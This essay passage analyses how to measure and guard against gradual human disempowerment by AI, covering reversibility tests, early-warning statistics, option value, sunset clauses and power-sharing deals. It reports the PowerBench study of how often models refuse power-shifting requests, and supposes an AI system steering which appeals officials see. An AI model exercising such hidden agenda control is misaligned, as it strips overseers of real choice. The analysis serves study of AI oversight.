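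Adoption figures are especially easy to misread. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any influence that matters. The Stanford lab found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew more slowly or fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, but it found no clear pattern in occupations where people work with AI. A useful metric would therefore record who makes the decisions as well as who uses the tool.

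Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose detecting shrinking options by counting coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if it needs every member to do so. Suppose three officials decide appeals by majority vote. Each of the three possible pairs is a minimal decisive coalition. If an AI system takes one seat, only one of those pairs is entirely human. If AI systems take two seats, they can always outvote the remaining official.

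This would show a change that counting the appeals decided, or the days they took, would miss. But even if humans kept all three seats, an AI system could choose which appeals and remedies the officials saw. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and someone would have to check for it separately.

### Testing whether people could take a task back

Low influence today does not prove that people have lost the means to regain it, as Sienicki and Sienicki's two-part definition makes clear. A direct test of reversibility would ask four questions. Suppose a city uses AI to dispatch its ambulances:

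- **Who could undo this?** The council can cancel the contract, but only the supplier can hand over the records.
- **At what cost?** The city would need 40 dispatchers and a control room.
- **How fast?** It would take nine months, mostly for training.
- **Has anyone tried?** Staff ran the service by hand for one night, three years ago.

The trend in these answers matters more than any single answer. If ambulances arrive a little sooner every year while the time needed to restore human dispatch grows from two days to nine months, the service is improving, but the switch to automated dispatch is becoming harder to reverse. An ordinary performance report would not include that restoration time.

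Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep the expertise and institutional knowledge needed to do so. The fourth question is the best check on such an assessment, because managers who chose the automation have a reason to be optimistic about reversing it, and a trial might prove them wrong. Even a successful trial covers only one organisation. Twenty cities might each plan to rehire the same retired dispatchers, and the plan would work only for the first.

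The questions are also more useful for learning whether someone can reverse an arrangement than whether they would want to. The council may be able to cancel the contract but never want to, because the savings are already in its budget. The answer to the first question should therefore be someone who has the authority to reverse the arrangement and would lose something if it went wrong.

### Warning signs before a threshold

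If a loss has a threshold, a theory called critical slowing down may help people detect it before they reach it. Scientists use the theory to study lakes, ice sheets and other complex systems. As a system approaches a threshold where its resting point disappears, it takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) explains that, in data, each measurement comes to resemble the one before it more closely and the swings get larger.

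In a simple model of the effect, small random shocks arrive every week, and a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains a week later. The variance of the swings is then the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*².

| Fraction left after a week (*a*) | Time for half a disturbance to fade | Variance of swings, compared with that of the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 weeks | 5.3 times |
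| 0.99 | 69 weeks | 50 times |

An analyst could look for signs of shrinking options in an institution by measuring, for example, how long a benefits office takes to clear its backlog after each computer failure.

The signal may come late. In the earlier model of lost skill, when the pressure is halfway to the threshold, recovery is still about two thirds as fast as at the start. It falls to a tenth of its starting speed only just before the drop. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting parts, the usual signals may emerge only very close to the threshold, later than in one-dimensional models like this one.

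Early warning signals have a mixed record on real data. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports this result for collapsing bee colonies. Among the studies it cites, one found early warnings before a lake turned murky with algae, another found that such signals have limited use on lake data, and a third found that they falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. A 2016 study cited by *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* (2024) found no critical slowing down before financial meltdowns, though it suggested that rising variability might still be a sign of risk.

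*Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes several ways the method can fail. A large random shock can knock a stable system into another state without any slowing beforehand. Harmless transitions can produce the same signals as catastrophic ones, and so can some kinds of changing background noise. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that researchers with enough freedom to choose the data, filters and alarm levels can find signals that accurately detect past tipping points but fail on future ones.

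The theory is also of limited use for gradual lock-in because it suits only the unnoticed threshold described earlier. An outside shock may break a fragile society without warning, and when a society's options narrow steadily, there is no threshold to warn of.

False alarms would also be common if few institutions were in danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agencies are close to a threshold, and a test flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. It would flag 230 agencies, only 40 of which are close to a threshold, and miss ten that are. That might justify a closer look at the 230, but it would hardly justify ordering all of them to stop using AI.

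### What PowerBench measures

The people a would-be ruler relies on may refuse to help, which is one barrier to permanent rule. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI models refuse, giving 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, 576 requests for help in shifting power. Some requests would give the user power without taking it from anyone, some would take power from someone else without giving it to the user, and the rest would transfer power from someone else to the user. Another 192 requests shifted no power but were of kinds that models often decline.

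| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The three kinds of power-shifting request ranked in the same order by refusal rate for all 24 models. Refusals of requests to take power rose with the number of people who stood to lose, from 13.8% when the target was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, with no such trend in the control requests. This is some evidence that models respond to the shift in power itself. The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

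A higher refusal rate is not always better, since the requests involved no illegal means and some ways of taking power from someone are legitimate, such as winning an election. The average also doesn't show how well refusals would protect anyone, because individual models refused between 1.0% and 35.1% of the power-shifting requests, and a determined user could go to the one that refused least. The test recorded only each model's first answer, with reasoning mode turned off, and an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal.

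Martorell and colleagues say they measured bias in refusals, not the effect on who holds power. PowerBench could show that a new model had become more willing to help with power grabs, but not whether a government had stopped needing human officials, or whether a model that refuses in a chat window would also refuse while running a ministry's payroll.

### The value of waiting

Weak warning signs are a reason to be careful before taking irreversible steps. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in the development of natural areas. Someone who leaves a valley alone can still flood it next year, but flooding it is permanent. If they might learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

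Suppose a ministry is considering replacing all its tax inspectors with AI. The change is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80. A one-year pilot would reveal which, but the ministry would lose 10 in benefits if the system turned out to be good.

- **Automate now, with no way back:** 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10
- **Run the pilot, then automate only if it succeeds:** 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45
- **Automate now, but keep the means to reverse at a total cost of 20:** 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40

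Waiting is worth 35 more than an irreversible commitment, even though that commitment looks worthwhile on average. Keeping a way back captures most of the same gain, and if the total cost of a failed attempt were below 10, automating at once would be better than waiting. Cheap reversal and waiting are partial substitutes, so a ministry that is determined not to wait has more reason to spend money on keeping its inspectors in practice.

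The example may make waiting look better than it is, because it assumes that a year is long enough to learn the truth. If the pilot taught the ministry nothing and it automated anyway, the plan would be worth 0.5 × 90 − 0.5 × 80 = 5, less than acting immediately. Gradual losses of influence may take decades to appear, so a one-year pilot could easily show only that the system collects taxes well. Delay can also close options, for example if a rival uses the time to gain a lead that can't be overcome.

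### Sunset clauses, drills and divided authority

A sunset clause makes a law or power lapse on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. Supporters of an AI system must then assemble a majority to keep it, rather than leaving opponents to assemble one to remove it. The clause is useful only if refusing to renew is a real option. If the city in the earlier example has no dispatchers left when the date arrives, councillors will renew the contract whatever they think of it, so the reversibility test belongs in every renewal debate.

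Expiry dates can also end restraints worth keeping. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A sensible default is therefore to let new powers lapse and keep restraints on power in force. A milder alternative is a scheduled review. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) mentions that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. The paper also warns that when an agreement is about to end, each side may race to strengthen its position, and whoever has become stronger can demand better terms.

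An office can answer the fourth question of the reversibility test by rehearsing manual operation. It could switch off its AI for a day every few months, without telling staff the date, and record the errors, the backlog and how long it takes to return to normal. Because each drill is a small shock of known size, it also gives the office cleaner data on slowing recovery than waiting for accidents would. If the backlog takes two days to clear one year, three the next and seven the year after, managers have a reason to act whether or not a threshold exists.

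Organizers can rig drills, for instance by holding them on quiet days or giving staff only easy cases. The people who supervise AI need testing too. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers decisions they ought to reject to see whether they approve them. A commenter replied that this would mostly catch the failures its designers expected. The test would not reveal an overseer who spots a problem but says nothing for fear of legal liability, or an institution that takes months to respond.

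The third safeguard is to divide authority, so that no one body can extend AI's powers alone. Suppose three bodies must all approve an extension, and each has an independent 30% chance of blocking a harmful one. At least one will block it 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a single body. But applying the same rule to withdrawal makes reversal harder. If each body has an independent 60% chance of agreeing to withdraw the system, all three will agree only 22% of the time. It would be safer to require all three to approve an extension but let any one of them order a pause, though a single obstructive body could then stop useful work.

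These figures depend on independent judgment, which three bodies that take advice from the same AI model may not have.

### Rules that protect future choice

A sunset clause offers little protection if the government in power can repeal it. Keeping later generations free to choose may require making certain rules very hard to change now, which is itself a modest form of lock-in.

Some constitutions openly put certain rules beyond amendment. Germany's, for example, bars amendments that would abolish its basic democratic principles. Such clauses are meant to stop one temporary majority from taking the choice away from all later ones. But the people who write them also decide something for people who had no say, and may decide it badly. A clause that protects elections, opposition parties and expiry dates restricts later generations less than one that fixes a tax rate or a religion, because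 it leaves them the means to change almost everything else.

A ban on amendments is only as strong as the courts and officials who enforce it. Enforcement by AGI could make the ban far stronger, but it could also make any mistake in it much harder to correct. The ban also doesn't prevent losses that can happen without an amendment, such as legitimacy laundering or the disappearance of trained staff.

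MacAskill's more flexible idea, viatopia, is a halfway stage at which society is heading towards one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be (Forethought, *Viatopia*, 2026). He compares this to a teenager who does not know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep several open. He contrasts viatopia with designing an ideal society, which he thinks people have always done badly. He also contrasts it with solving only the most urgent problems, which gives no way to rank them when superintelligence brings many at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes low catastrophic risk, scientific knowledge, and debates in which better arguments win over time.

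The list also includes "preserving optionality" and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures that preserve it. These two goals can conflict. A group that wants to replace the official process of debate sees itself as exercising an option, while its opponents see it as attacking everyone else's options, and somebody has to decide which view to act on. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different worry, that a viatopia might eventually settle on a vision that seemed grand but was narrow. It might do better never to treat any answer as final. That would keep options open longest, but it would also rule out permanent bans, including a ban on slavery.

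Some agreements about the world after AGI are a reason to act early rather than wait, because they are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. If each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, because losing would leave it with a hundredth of that amount and winning would give it a hundred times as much. An equal split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, so both should accept it now. A side that was 95% sure of winning would refuse it.

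Such a deal could prevent one power from controlling everything, and a world with two systems at least allows comparison and exchange. But leaders would be dividing the future before they understood what it contained. Forethought compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth and most people quickly sold theirs for very little. It suggests capping how much anyone can commit, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim, and letting a later AI arbiter void deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

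Enforcement is harder, because a country about to win would have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Inspections, AI systems built to enforce the terms and a jointly built force might help, but nobody has tested them. In the replies to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and leaving wiser people to interpret them later. This would lock in less but require more trust in the interpreters. Michael Dickens preferred an agreement not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to make it safe.

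A world government would be the largest step towards permanence, though it could stop rivals from racing one another and enforce rules that no single country can. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) focuses mainly on the risk that one might arise by default, if progress became so fast that the first project to build AGI gained overwhelming power. It tentatively recommends that such a project belong to a coalition of democracies, so that the other members can resist if one turns authoritarian, and that its rules be explicitly temporary. The satellite organisation Intelsat, for example, began with interim arrangements and an agreement to renegotiate them.

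The argument against a world government is that people who lost control of it would have none of the outside help that aided many past recoveries. Temporary rules reduce this danger only if members still have some leverage when they renegotiate. Forethought points out that a coalition that included the whole supply chain for advanced chips would be harder for outsiders to threaten. For the same reason, outsiders could do less to rescue it. Its members would need to keep separate control over some means of stopping the project until they had agreed on the final terms.
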